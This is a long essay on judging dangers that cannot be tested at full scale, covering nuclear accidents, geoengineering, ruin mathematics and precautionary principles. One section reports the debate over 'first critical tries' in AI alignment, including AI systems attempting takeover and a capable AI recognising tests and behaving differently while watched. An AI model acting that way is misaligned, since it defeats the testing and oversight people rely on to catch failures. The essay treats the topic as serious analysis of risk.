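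This step is too strong. We may learn little from one full-scale test, but we can learn a great deal from many. Every airline flight takes place at a particular time in a particular aircraft, yet millions of flights together provide excellent evidence about the safety of flying. Reactor engineers lack this evidence about the worst accidents because they can't afford to repeat them. Häfele's claim about full-scale tests therefore depends on his final step, about the cost of the trials.

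Häfele wrote that every country is too small for such trials, and that eventually "even the globe itself is too small". A boilermaker can learn from an explosion because it leaves almost everything else intact, including other boilers, other engineers and somewhere to build the next model. As a possible accident approaches global scale, it would leave less and less intact. Häfele coined the word "hypotheticality", modelled on "criticality", for the condition of questions that experiment can never fully settle.

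For a single reactor, this conclusion looks exaggerated. Chernobyl contaminated several countries but left most of the world unharmed, and reactor operators have since learned from it and from many lesser events. Häfele did say "eventually", and he was considering a future in which nuclear power supplied much of the world's energy, but adding reactors would lead to more accidents before it led to a larger one. His reasoning applies better to nuclear war, which he also discussed. Armies had always improved new weapons by trying them in battle, but they cannot develop large-scale nuclear warfare that way.

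### Low doses, solar power and the climate

Häfele did not restrict hypotheticality to catastrophes. One of his main examples was the small dose of radiation that people receive from reactors working normally. Two critics of nuclear power, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, had estimated the cancers that would follow if everyone in the United States received the legal limit of 0.17 rem a year (the rem is a unit of radiation dose). In Häfele's simplified version, one rem causes up to 120 cancers per million people, so for 200 million people:

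0.17 × 120 × 200 = about 4,000 extra cases

At 0.005 rem, the most that people received in practice, the same calculation gives 120 extra cancers. But the evidence came from doses of about 50 rem or more, ten thousand times higher. Nobody could detect so few extra cases among the 300,000 cancers that Americans developed each year, so no experiment could show whether the calculation was right.

This question is unanswerable because any harm is too small to detect, which is almost the opposite of why the question about severe accidents is unanswerable. Similar questions arise about low doses of lead and many other poisons. So the fact that experiment can't settle a question about safety does not by itself distinguish technologies with global failure modes from older hazards.

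Häfele's remedy was to compare a new risk with the conditions of ordinary life, which he called "embedding". Natural radiation gave people about 0.12 rem a year on average, and a move from Pittsburgh to the Smoky Mountains could add 0.05 rem, ten times the dose from reactors. Embedding helps with small, steady risks, but much less with a rare disaster on a new scale, because ordinary life contains nothing similar.

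He also applied the idea to solar power, which many of his opponents preferred. He assumed that the world might one day need 100 trillion watts, roughly five times what it uses today, and that collectors would yield about 20 watts per square metre. The collectors would then cover 5 million square kilometres, about twenty times the area of West Germany. Häfele feared that they would change the balance of heat above them, first shifting rainfall, then altering regional climates and finally the temperature of the whole planet. Computer models would help, but nobody could check them with a full-scale experiment. He thought the same was true of all human effects on the climate, and of extracting heat from the Earth's crust on a scale that might cause earthquakes.

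The solar example shows a gap in his argument. A country can build collectors a few square kilometres at a time, monitor rainfall, and stop if it changes, even though there is only one climate and nobody can repeat the experiment or compare the result with an untouched Earth. Having one planet rules out trial and error only if the harm also arrives too fast for people to respond, or appears suddenly after a long period without warning.

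Häfele recommended repeated rounds of formal debate as a partial substitute for trial and error. In American licensing hearings, the designers of a nuclear plant had to answer specific objections by a deadline, usually over several rounds. He had tried to anticipate objections privately in his own work, but found that only the formal confrontation produced the analysis a design needed. He saw the same benefit in the arms control talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. He said the talks would have been an achievement even without a treaty because each side came to understand the other's reasoning.

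Debate can reveal an assumption that the designers have overlooked, but unlike a machine failure, it doesn't provide evidence that is outside the participants' control. If everyone at a hearing has the same mistaken idea of how the pumps and valves interact, more questions may not correct it.

### Four obstacles and a good record

Morone and Woodhouse described four obstacles to trial and error in environmental policy. The trial may involve the whole planet, the results may be irreversible, evidence of harm may take years to appear, and there may be too many possible problems to monitor. The last obstacle has no counterpart in the four-part argument. Regulators occupied with other things can miss even a harm that is local, reversible and quick to appear.

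Delay can also make remedies less effective while damage accumulates. Morone and Woodhouse quote researchers who built computer models of the world economy and environment. The researchers warned that physical and social processes have momentum, so an early change in policy achieves more with less effort than the same change made later. If a government waits for certainty, the remedy may no longer work.

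After listing these obstacles, Morone and Woodhouse expected to find that the United States had handled its risky technologies badly, but they found that no civilian technology had caused a catastrophe there. They judged that the average American had less to fear from pesticides in the 1980s than in the 1960s. According to most careful estimates, chemicals in workplaces and consumer products, together with air and water pollution, caused 4% to 10% of cancer deaths, far fewer than tobacco did.

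They considered whether the country had been lucky, whether the worst effects had not yet appeared, and whether officials had dealt with each danger separately without learning anything general. They favoured a fourth explanation, that regulators had gradually developed sensible strategies, such as starting cautiously and testing in advance.

The record shows that people can still manage some hazards when ordinary trial and error is difficult, but it is poor evidence about terminal failures. Every country whose record can be studied has survived so far, whether through good methods or good luck, and a few decades could pass without a catastrophe even if the annual risk were serious. Regulators also did best in cases where they could run smaller tests or respond over many years.

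### What it costs to forbid a trial

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), defended trial and error against a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new without first showing that it will do no harm. Taken literally, the rule would prevent all action, because nobody knows exactly how a new thing will turn out. A weaker version would still make new things more expensive to try. People would then live with the dangers of older products for longer and lose the knowledge they would have gained from further trials.

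The polio vaccine illustrates learning by trial and error. In 1955, soon after its release in the United States, batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus. They paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The government halted vaccination, tightened its manufacturing rules and started again. Annual polio cases in the country fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than a thousand within ten years. If officials had demanded proof beforehand that no batch would ever be faulty, the ten people would have lived, but many more would have died or become paralysed during the wait.

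Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas had argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that suppressing a danger in one place often moves it elsewhere, where it may do more harm because the people it reaches have no experience of it. Banning one source of energy, for example, can increase the use of another.

These are strong arguments against demanding proof of safety. They are weaker against the conclusion that some technologies need a method other than trial and error, since proof is not the only alternative to waiting for accidents. Wildavsky also described trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones. This works when small trials are possible and the loss from any one of them is limited. The faulty vaccine harmed a few hundred people, and the doctors who investigated it could use what they learned to protect others. A trial that killed everyone would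 also end the series of trials from which Wildavsky expected the benefits.

Refusing the technology is not always safe either. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. A healthy person with enough money would refuse, but a poor person with an illness that the money could cure might reasonably consider it. In Baum's "great downside dilemma", human civilisation faces this choice about a technology that would greatly improve life if it worked but might destroy civilisation if it failed. Without the technology, people would have to live with whatever problems it could have solved.

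Baum's fullest example is stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spreading particles high in the atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles fall out within years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If they stopped, temperatures would quickly rise towards the level they would have reached without the particles, and farmers might not know which crops to plant. Responsible governments would have strong reasons to continue, but a war or a pandemic might prevent them. The sudden warming would then strike people already struggling with another disaster. Baum thinks this "double catastrophe" could cause human extinction.

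Not using the particles also carries a grave risk. Sweating stops cooling people when the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, goes above 35°C. In some scenarios of extreme warming, much of the world's land would sometimes exceed that limit, and people without air conditioning would die. Whether the gamble is worth taking therefore depends partly on how bad the warming becomes.

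The dilemma is harder in some of the cases Baum describes than in others. In 1974 astronomers at Arecibo, in Puerto Rico, sent a radio message towards a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. Nobody knows whether contact with another civilisation would help or harm humanity, and the earliest possible reply would arrive about 50,000 years after the message left, too late for anyone to learn anything useful from the trial. But as far as anyone knows, humanity loses very little by not sending such messages, so caution seems easy to justify in this case.

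Some technologies may avoid the dilemma. Baum includes nuclear fusion power among them, though Häfele had denied that fusion reactors would be clean. For the others, how long people can prepare depends on how much harm delay would do. A society where life is tolerable and no need is urgent can run small tests for decades, while one facing a disaster may have to act on much less evidence.

### Whether smaller failures come first

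A common reply to the argument is that a technology's worst failure rarely comes first. Weaker or smaller versions fail earlier, people survive those failures, and engineers use what they learn to build the next version. The fullest recent dispute about this reply concerns the alignment of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intended.

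In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try". People can gather information from weaker systems, but once a system can kill everyone, a serious enough mistake will leave nobody to correct it. He thought human scientists could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as they have had for most scientific problems.

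The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often moved between two claims. The first, which Christiano accepted, is that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. The second is that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejected this because researchers can study failures in weak systems and find out which remedies work. He thought the real difficulty was more institutional than scientific. Nothing would force companies to solve the problem before they built a dangerous system, or show them clearly which of their experiments resembled it.

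Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, defined the critical try more exactly. It begins, if it ever does, when AI systems first become able to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Before then, people might catch a system attempting to take over and learn from the attempt, much as armed forces can learn from near misses with nuclear weapons. Carlsmith added that people sometimes do complicated things correctly the first time, such as landing on the moon, usually by practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones. He recognised that the central worry about AI is that such practice may not be possible. As one response, he suggested preventing any single AI system from ever being in a position to take over.

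### Yudkowsky's three examples

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 because he thought his critics had misunderstood him. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he accepts that people can learn from earlier systems. He argues that they may still not learn enough, and offers three historical examples.

The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Nobody could go and repair it, but its designers had enabled it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery. By mistake, the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna and so cut off the radio link they needed to correct errors, including this one.

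NASA lost the Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier missions, understood the relevant physics thoroughly and could test equipment in a vacuum, but no ground test could reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Häfele would have attributed this failure to unknown conditions rather than unknown laws.

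The Maginot Line was a system of fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders expected the Ardennes forests to slow a German attack long enough for them to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army got through too quickly, and France fell within weeks. The French had based the line on careful study of the First World War, but some of the lessons they drew misled them.

Yudkowsky also accuses his opponents of a "fallacy of composition", the mistake of assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts. An army can lose many battles without losing the war, but it may get only one attempt at the war. Someone who starts a shoe company can make many bad shoes while learning to make a good one, but will usually run out of money after one failed company. A project that can recover from some mistakes may therefore be unable to recover from others. Harmless failures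 of the parts do not guarantee that the whole will fail harmlessly, just as, in Häfele's point about testing components, successful tests of the parts do not guarantee that the whole will work.

Unlike a reactor or a spacecraft, a capable AI system may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Yudkowsky compares testing such a system to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. An honest person and a patient thief would both return the ten dollars. He concludes that sensible engineers would not attempt to build a superintelligence with present methods, just as sensible aerospace engineers would refuse to build a contagious virus meant to stop ageing.

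The three examples show that preparation can fail even when competent people take it seriously, but not how often it fails, since Yudkowsky chose them because they ended badly. Many spacecraft have reached Mars, including Viking 1, and Carlsmith could match each failure with a first attempt that succeeded. A commenter also pointed out that the campaign of 1940 was a single attempt for the Germans too, and their plan worked. Having only one attempt makes failure permanent, but how likely failure is depends on how hard the task is and how well people have prepared.

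### The dispute about how much carries over

The exchange under the essay began with an argument about whether Christiano, Carlsmith and others had misrepresented Yudkowsky. Most participants turned out to agree that people may at some point face a failure they can't correct, and that they can learn from correctable failures before then. They disagreed about how much those earlier lessons would help. One commenter compared this to asking whether a painter will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, which can't be answered by pointing out that each sale brings in money.

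Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism of Yudkowsky was among those under discussion, restated his view that each new level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially change that probability. He said the size of the change depends on how much time researchers have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks thought Yudkowsky had explained how such work could fail without engaging with the best reasons to expect it to succeed. Another participant complained that the essay lacked the arguments needed to estimate how much would carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones.

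Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, defined "first" and "critical" separately. A try is critical if its failure would be unacceptable, and it is a first try to the extent that it differs from everything people have done before. The first rocket to reach orbit was very much a first try, while an eleventh flight to the space station in a capsule of the same design is hardly one, even though the astronauts' lives still depend on it. People can therefore reduce the danger by testing in more realistic conditions, which makes a try less novel, or by adding safeguards that limit the damage, which makes it less critical.

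Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI systems may help to build the next. If each has a one-in-three chance of failure and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is

1 − (2/3)^n

If each try independently has a 1/3 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 56% over two tries and 87% over five, and it becomes almost certain with enough tries. But this calculation assumes that people learn nothing from a success that would make the next try safer. If each success instead halves the chance of failure on the next try, from 1/3 to 1/6, then 1/12 and so on, the total chance of failure never rises above about 53%, however many tries there are. The two calculations start with the same risk and differ only in how much people learn along the way. Kokotajlo is pessimistic, mainly because competing companies may be unwilling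 to slow down. He put the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if they continue with their current plans, though he thinks governments might still agree on better rules.

A threat of extinction can allow several attempts to prevent it, as long as a failed attempt leaves time and resources for another. An approaching asteroid, for example, mainly imposes a time limit. If there is time for two missions to deflect it, engineers can learn from the first and improve the second. They couldn't improve a shield close to the Earth in this way, because nobody could find out whether it worked until the asteroid arrived.

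What a smaller failure teaches about a larger one also depends on whether they have the same cause. Some faults appear in weak systems and get steadily worse in stronger ones, so engineers can study them early. Others give no sign below a threshold. One commenter imagined physicists who feared that a bomb of a certain power would ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful would not reassure them unless they had a theory that connected the small explosions with the large one.

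Experience with small satellites gives a rough idea of when lessons from one system carry over to another. Universities and small companies often build satellites called CubeSats from standard parts. A former aerospace engineer in the exchange reported that, until about 2009, around half of all CubeSats never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The figure later fell to about 20%. He attributed most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design and to teams that bought components with a record of successful flights. On his account, builders learned most from earlier satellites that were nearly identical to their own, and teams attempting something new still failed often.

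AI developers could collect similar evidence by recording, before they train each more capable system, what they expect from it based on their work on weaker ones. If their predictions were repeatedly wrong about systems only slightly stronger than the last, confidence about a much larger step would be hard to defend. Accurate predictions would support Christiano and Marks, but less strongly if the stronger systems could recognise when researchers were testing them.

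## Whether an unrecoverable loss is more than a very large loss

Wildavsky's case for trial and error assumes that there will be more trials. An investor who loses half her money can invest the rest and recover, but one who loses all of it has nothing left to invest. Probability theorists call a loss that ends the series of trials "ruin". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis weights each gain and loss by its probability and adds them up. People who worry about ruin think this method can mislead anyone who has only one fortune or one planet to lose.

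### Many players and one player

In a hypothetical game, a large number of players start with equal sums and bet everything they have in every round. Each bet has a 99% chance of increasing a player's money by 5% and a 1% chance of taking all of it. The players' average wealth grows by about 4% a round, and after 100 rounds it is about 48 times what they started with, but only about 37% of them (0.99^100) have any money left. After 1,000 rounds only about one in 23,000 does, and the average keeps rising because those few are enormously rich.

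A company that backed all the players and split their money equally after each round could rely on the 4%, but a single player who kept betting would almost certainly end with nothing.

*Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) calls a system "ergodic" if the average over many players at one moment equals the average for one player over a long time, and adds that real systems seldom are. According to *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), the physicists Boltzmann and Maxwell used the first average instead of the second to simplify their mathematics, though both had misgivings.

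The averages can differ even if nobody reaches zero. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives an example in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the average is about $13,000 and the typical player has about 50 cents.

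*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) points out that the average is a good guide when each stake is tiny compared with what the player owns. A country that loses a steamboat or a factory is roughly in this position. Humanity as a whole is in the position of the single player, because there is no second humanity to share its winnings with. An economist can still calculate an average over possible futures and include everything that would be lost with the species. But only one of those futures will happen, and if it is extinction, good outcomes in the others can't make up for it.

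### How quickly the risk has to fall

The chance of surviving n years is the product of the chances of surviving each one. If p1, p2 and so on are the yearly risks, and all of them are small, then

chance of survival = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − pn) ≈ e^−(p1 + p2 + ... + pn)

Long-run survival depends on the sum of the yearly risks. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival falls towards zero. If it stays finite, there is some chance that the loss never happens, which statisticians call the "cure fraction" (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, 2021).

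The table below shows five ways a yearly risk of ruin might change from a starting value of 1%. The 1% is invented, and all the numbers are illustrative. The learning curves use the formula from the first section, with years in place of experience.

| Path of the yearly risk | Survival for 100 years | Survival for 1,000 years | Survival without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 37% | About 1 in 23,000 | 0 |
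| Learning curve, b = 0.32 | 72% | 20% | 0 |
| Learning curve, b = 1 | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| Learning curve, b = 1.5 | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Falls by 2% every year | 65% | 61% | 61% |

With b at 0.32, as in the first section's example, learning almost doubles the chance of surviving a century. But each doubling of experience takes twice as long as the one before, so the risk falls more and more slowly. By year 1,000 the yearly risk is about 0.1%, but the yearly risks add up to about 1.6 and the total is still growing. If the risk instead fell by 2% every year, the chance of surviving the first century would be lower. The chance of surviving ten centuries would be much higher, because the total would never exceed 0.5.

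For a learning curve with exponent b, total risk over all time is finite only if b is above 1. At exactly 1, the chance of survival eventually reaches zero, but it takes about 10^30 years to fall to a half, so the eventual decline has no practical importance. At 0.32, the decline matters within a period as long as recorded history. Even 0.32 may be too high for a technology whose failure is terminal, because engineers usually measure learning curves on machines whose failures they can learn from.

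*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) shows that there is "no mathematical objection" to surviving indefinitely, provided the yearly chance of survival rises towards certainty quickly enough. In an example from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), new technology raises the yearly risk in proportion to (1 + t)^k, where t is time, while safety measures reduce it in proportion to (1 + t)^−2. If k is slightly below 1, the yearly risks add up to a finite total and civilisation may last, but if k is slightly above 1, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain, even though the yearly risk still falls towards zero.

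### Why people put up with a low yearly risk

If the yearly risk of ruin is 1%, the chance of ruin is about 5% over a government's five-year term and 63% over a century. Each government receives most of the benefits of taking the risk while it is in office, but later generations bear most of the danger. The next government faces the same choice, and accepting the risk for another year again looks tolerable.

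Nuclear deterrence may make major wars rarer but a failure of deterrence far worse. The plan to cool the planet with particles may involve a similar tradeoff, and Baum worried that a war or a pandemic might interrupt it. In 1986, the sociologist Howard Schuman and colleagues found that Americans tended to see nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, and unemployment and inflation as present problems.

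A risky technology may be hard to stop later. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma in which people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, too much depends on it. A low yearly risk can therefore last for a century without anyone deciding to accept it for that long.

### The precautionary principle of Taleb and colleagues

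*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases a rule for governments on the mathematics of ruin. Under this rule, if people have reason to suspect that an action could severely harm health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. Those proposing the action must supply the evidence.

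They limit the rule to harm that is irreversible and "systemic", meaning that it can spread through the whole system. Local harm belongs to ordinary risk management, where governments can weigh costs against benefits and a failure in one place helps people elsewhere to do better. The other distinction they draw is between thin and heavy tails. Body weight has a thin tail, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Wealth has a heavy one, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases:

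| | Harm stays local | Harm can spread everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tail | Safe | Safe, but calculate the risks |
| Heavy tail | Safe with rigorous risk management | Apply the precautionary principle |

Connections between places can move a hazard into the last case. Banks became more dependent on one another in the late twentieth century, and economists took statistics from this calm period as evidence of stability until the crash of 2008.

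Taleb and colleagues leave nuclear energy to ordinary risk management, as long as countries use it in small quantities. They accept that a meltdown could do great damage, but think that the danger is well studied and that the damage would stay local. They would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear energy on a large scale, though they don't specify what counts as large, and they are uneasy about waste that stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years.

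They apply the principle to genetically modified crops. Crops reproduce and can cross with wild plants, so nobody can be sure of recalling them, and farmers grow a few varieties over huge areas. They argue that in traditional breeding changes spread slowly and a harmful variety dies out locally before it gets far, whereas genetic engineering skips this long test. They compare the argument that the crops could prevent famine to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money.

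Biologists and writers on risk have attacked this part of the paper. Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, made three main objections:

- The paper changes the principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. That does not require near-certainty of safety before anyone acts.
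- "Genetically modified organism" is not a coherent class. Breeders have produced very similar plants by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, and nobody proposes to treat those as a threat to the planet. Syrup and oil from modified maize are the same as from any other maize.
- No crop can spread uncontrollably across the Earth, while radioactive pollution is a strange thing to call local.

The first objection is correct about the wording. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, calls the Rio version of the principle relatively weak and contrasts it with stronger versions that focus on the worst outcome. But a stronger version can still be a good principle. The third objection is partly unfair, because Tagliabue also accuses the paper of calling a nuclear holocaust local, when the paper discusses nuclear power stations, not weapons.

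The second objection is stronger. Tagliabue (2018), in *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics*, counts more than 3,000 plant varieties that breeders produced with radiation or chemicals, and argues that regulators should judge each plant by its properties, whatever method produced it. On the project page *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues reply that they mean transgenic organisms, which carry genes transferred from elsewhere, and that these pose a distinct class of risk.

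Other critics asked how a crop could cause ruin at all. Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs* includes the complaint that none of the studies the paper cites points to anything like extinction. Parrott Lab, a group at the University of Georgia, takes the argument to be that one modified crop would take over the world's fields and a new disease would then destroy it, and says this ignores basic biological limits. A post on the Neurologica blog, *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), judged the mathematics rigorous but the argument too absolute and biologically naive.

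Taleb and colleagues anticipated objections from biologists by writing that, to understand a gambler's ruin at roulette, one asks an expert on probability and not the carpenter who built the wheel. But the expert on probability already knows the possible outcomes at roulette. With a new genetically modified crop, the dispute is about whether ruin is a possible outcome, and that is a question for biologists. The later *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle* calls genetic modification a "subplot", and the rest of the argument can stand without it, since the distinction between local harm and systemic ruin is useful even if Taleb and colleagues applied it badly.

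### Jonas's rule

The philosopher Hans Jonas had reached a similar rule through ethics in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Almost any action that affects other people is partly a bet with something of theirs, and Jonas thought such bets were unavoidable. But he held that nobody may stake everything others have merely to improve their lives, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. On his view, a statesman may risk the nation's existence to save it from destruction, but not to give it a more splendid future.

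Jonas argued that no one may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. He held that humanity has no right to suicide, even if a person may perhaps choose to die, and that no one can consent on behalf of people who are not yet born. He concluded that if a decision could end humanity, decision makers should treat that outcome as if it were certain, even if it is doubtful.

Jonas's rule doesn't depend on an estimate of probability or a claim that the loss is infinite. It clearly forbids gambling with the species for profit or prestige. It gives less help with nuclear deterrence, whose defenders say they are averting an evil and that giving up the weapons could also lead to a catastrophic war. The rule also protects the "essence" of humanity as well as its existence, and people disagree about what that essence includes.

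### Insurance and the unharmed remainder

In *Risk Society* (1986) and later writings, the sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that insurance and compensation were designed for accidents with limits in space and time, and that the largest technological hazards no longer have those limits. Both institutions require that someone outside the accident is left to pay and that there is still something for the money to buy.

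Suppose 10,000 households each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $200,000 house to fire in a given year. An insurer expects about ten fires and can cover them by charging each household $200, plus expenses. Now suppose the houses stand so close together that they would all burn in a single fire once in a thousand years. The average loss is still $200 per household a year, but the insurer would owe $2 billion at once, and every policyholder would be homeless. A larger insurer in another city could take on part of the risk, but no insurer would be left to pay if a fire burned every city.

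Beck thought nuclear power had already passed this limit, citing private insurers' reluctance to cover it. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives him some support. Private companies would insure a reactor for only $60 million, so the government added $500 million and capped liability at the total of $560 million. A study for the Atomic Energy Commission that year estimated that a very severe accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Since 2024, each site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance, and the owners of all American power reactors would have to contribute after a larger accident, bringing the total to about $16 billion. The Act leaves any compensation beyond that to Congress.

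That may be far too little. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. Japanese law doesn't cap an operator's liability, but Fukushima's operator could not have paid that much, and the state had to support it. A cap also weakens an owner's reasons to take care, as does the possibility of bankruptcy, since a company can't lose more than it owns.

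But in both countries, others could still pay. Reactor owners in other states would contribute after an American accident, and taxpayers and electricity customers far from Fukushima contributed after the Japanese one. Legislatures can raise a liability cap or abolish it, so reactor liability is a question of degree and of who should bear the cost. Beck's point applies better to nuclear war. In the worse cases of the famine study described earlier, billions of people would have no food, and money can't buy grain that nobody has grown, so compensation can fail well before a disaster becomes terminal.

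### Individuals and small societies

One objection is that ruin is nothing new. Everyone dies, and whole societies have disappeared, as the Norse settlements in Greenland did in the fifteenth century, yet people still accept the risk of ruin when they cross roads or settle new lands.

Taleb and colleagues answer that one person's fatal mistake at a crossing does not spread to other people, who may even become more careful. Eubanks makes the point more exactly with computer data. Suppose a hard drive has a 50% chance of surviving each year. The owner adds one copy a year in a separate place and replaces any failed drive by copying a surviving one. The data then have about a 29% chance of lasting forever, even though each drive soon fails. But if there is any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys all the drives together, such as a giant comet impact, the chance of lasting forever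 drops to zero.

For most of history, human societies were like the separate drives. The Norse in Greenland died out while Iceland and Norway carried on, and the Black Death never reached the Americas. The loss was total for the people who died, and their deaths matter no less because others survived, but the survivors could continue and learn. A danger that can reach every society at once removes that protection. Eubanks concludes that something which exists in only one copy has to predict dangers to survive, because it would not be around to learn from a fatal one.

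### Global failures that people survive

Most global failures are survivable, and even the largest war in the famine study left survivors. The ruin argument does not apply directly to survivable events, and calculations that treat every nuclear war as the end of humanity overstate the risk of extinction.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the yearly chance of a nuclear war is 1% and that one such war in ten would be terminal. The yearly chance of a terminal war is then 0.1%, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. The chance of at least one nuclear war in the first century would still be 63%.

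In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would also prevent everything that later generations might have done. Someone who gives little weight to people not yet born will disagree.

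### Whether the argument forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle. *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology* quotes him as saying that it "forbids action, inaction, and everything in between", because there are risks on all sides.

Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an effectively infinite loss, so any real chance of it outweighs any benefit. This doesn't affect most decisions, since crossing a street or giving a vaccine does not threaten the species. They also prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new technology to counter it. But if every available option carries some chance of ruin, every option has an infinite expected loss, and the rule can't choose among them.

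Some chance of ruin always remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. They also argue that stopping growth doesn't make a society safe. If dangerous technology already exists and nothing changes, the yearly risk stays constant and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. A society that kept returning to 1924 would repeatedly face the dangers of the following century. In their model, growth can help by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero.

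This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that inaction is free of risk, but a weaker case for hurrying. Their basic result assumes that safe and dangerous technologies speed up together. They also acknowledge that some risks come from trying something new, and that a society can avoid those risks by not trying it. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version of their paper, called that version's equation for the yearly risk a vast simplification with little evidence behind it.

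A more workable rule compares the total chance of ruin under each option. Suppose a society can either live with a constant yearly risk of 0.1% or adopt a technology that carries a single 5% risk at the start and then reduces the yearly risk to 0.01%. Living with the constant risk gives a better chance of survival over ten years (99% against 95%), but adopting the technology is safer over any period longer than about 57 years, and over a century it gives a 94% chance against 90%. A rule that rejects any chance of ruin would forbid both options. Comparing them requires an estimate of the technology's initial risk.

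## Judging a danger that cannot be tested at full scale

Analysts have to estimate a technology's initial risk of ruin from indirect evidence, such as known physics, the failure rates of its parts, or a record without catastrophe so far, because they cannot try it many times and count the disasters. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, were probably the first to make such an estimate with the whole planet at stake.

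### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what it would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb started this reaction and the reaction heated the neighbouring air enough to keep going, it might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Compton's later account, retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Oppenheimer feared that the bomb might also set off the hydrogen in the oceans. The two men concluded that they needed further experiments to rule out a runaway reaction, according to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan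 Project astrophysics* (2024).

Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, checked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere by fusing nitrogen nuclei. Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. A nitrogen nucleus has seven protons, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. Bethe thought it extremely unlikely that they would overcome this repulsion. In a 1991 interview reproduced in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that by the time of the first test he had been completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite.

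Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Fusion heats the nuclei, collisions pass some of that heat to electrons, and the electrons give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

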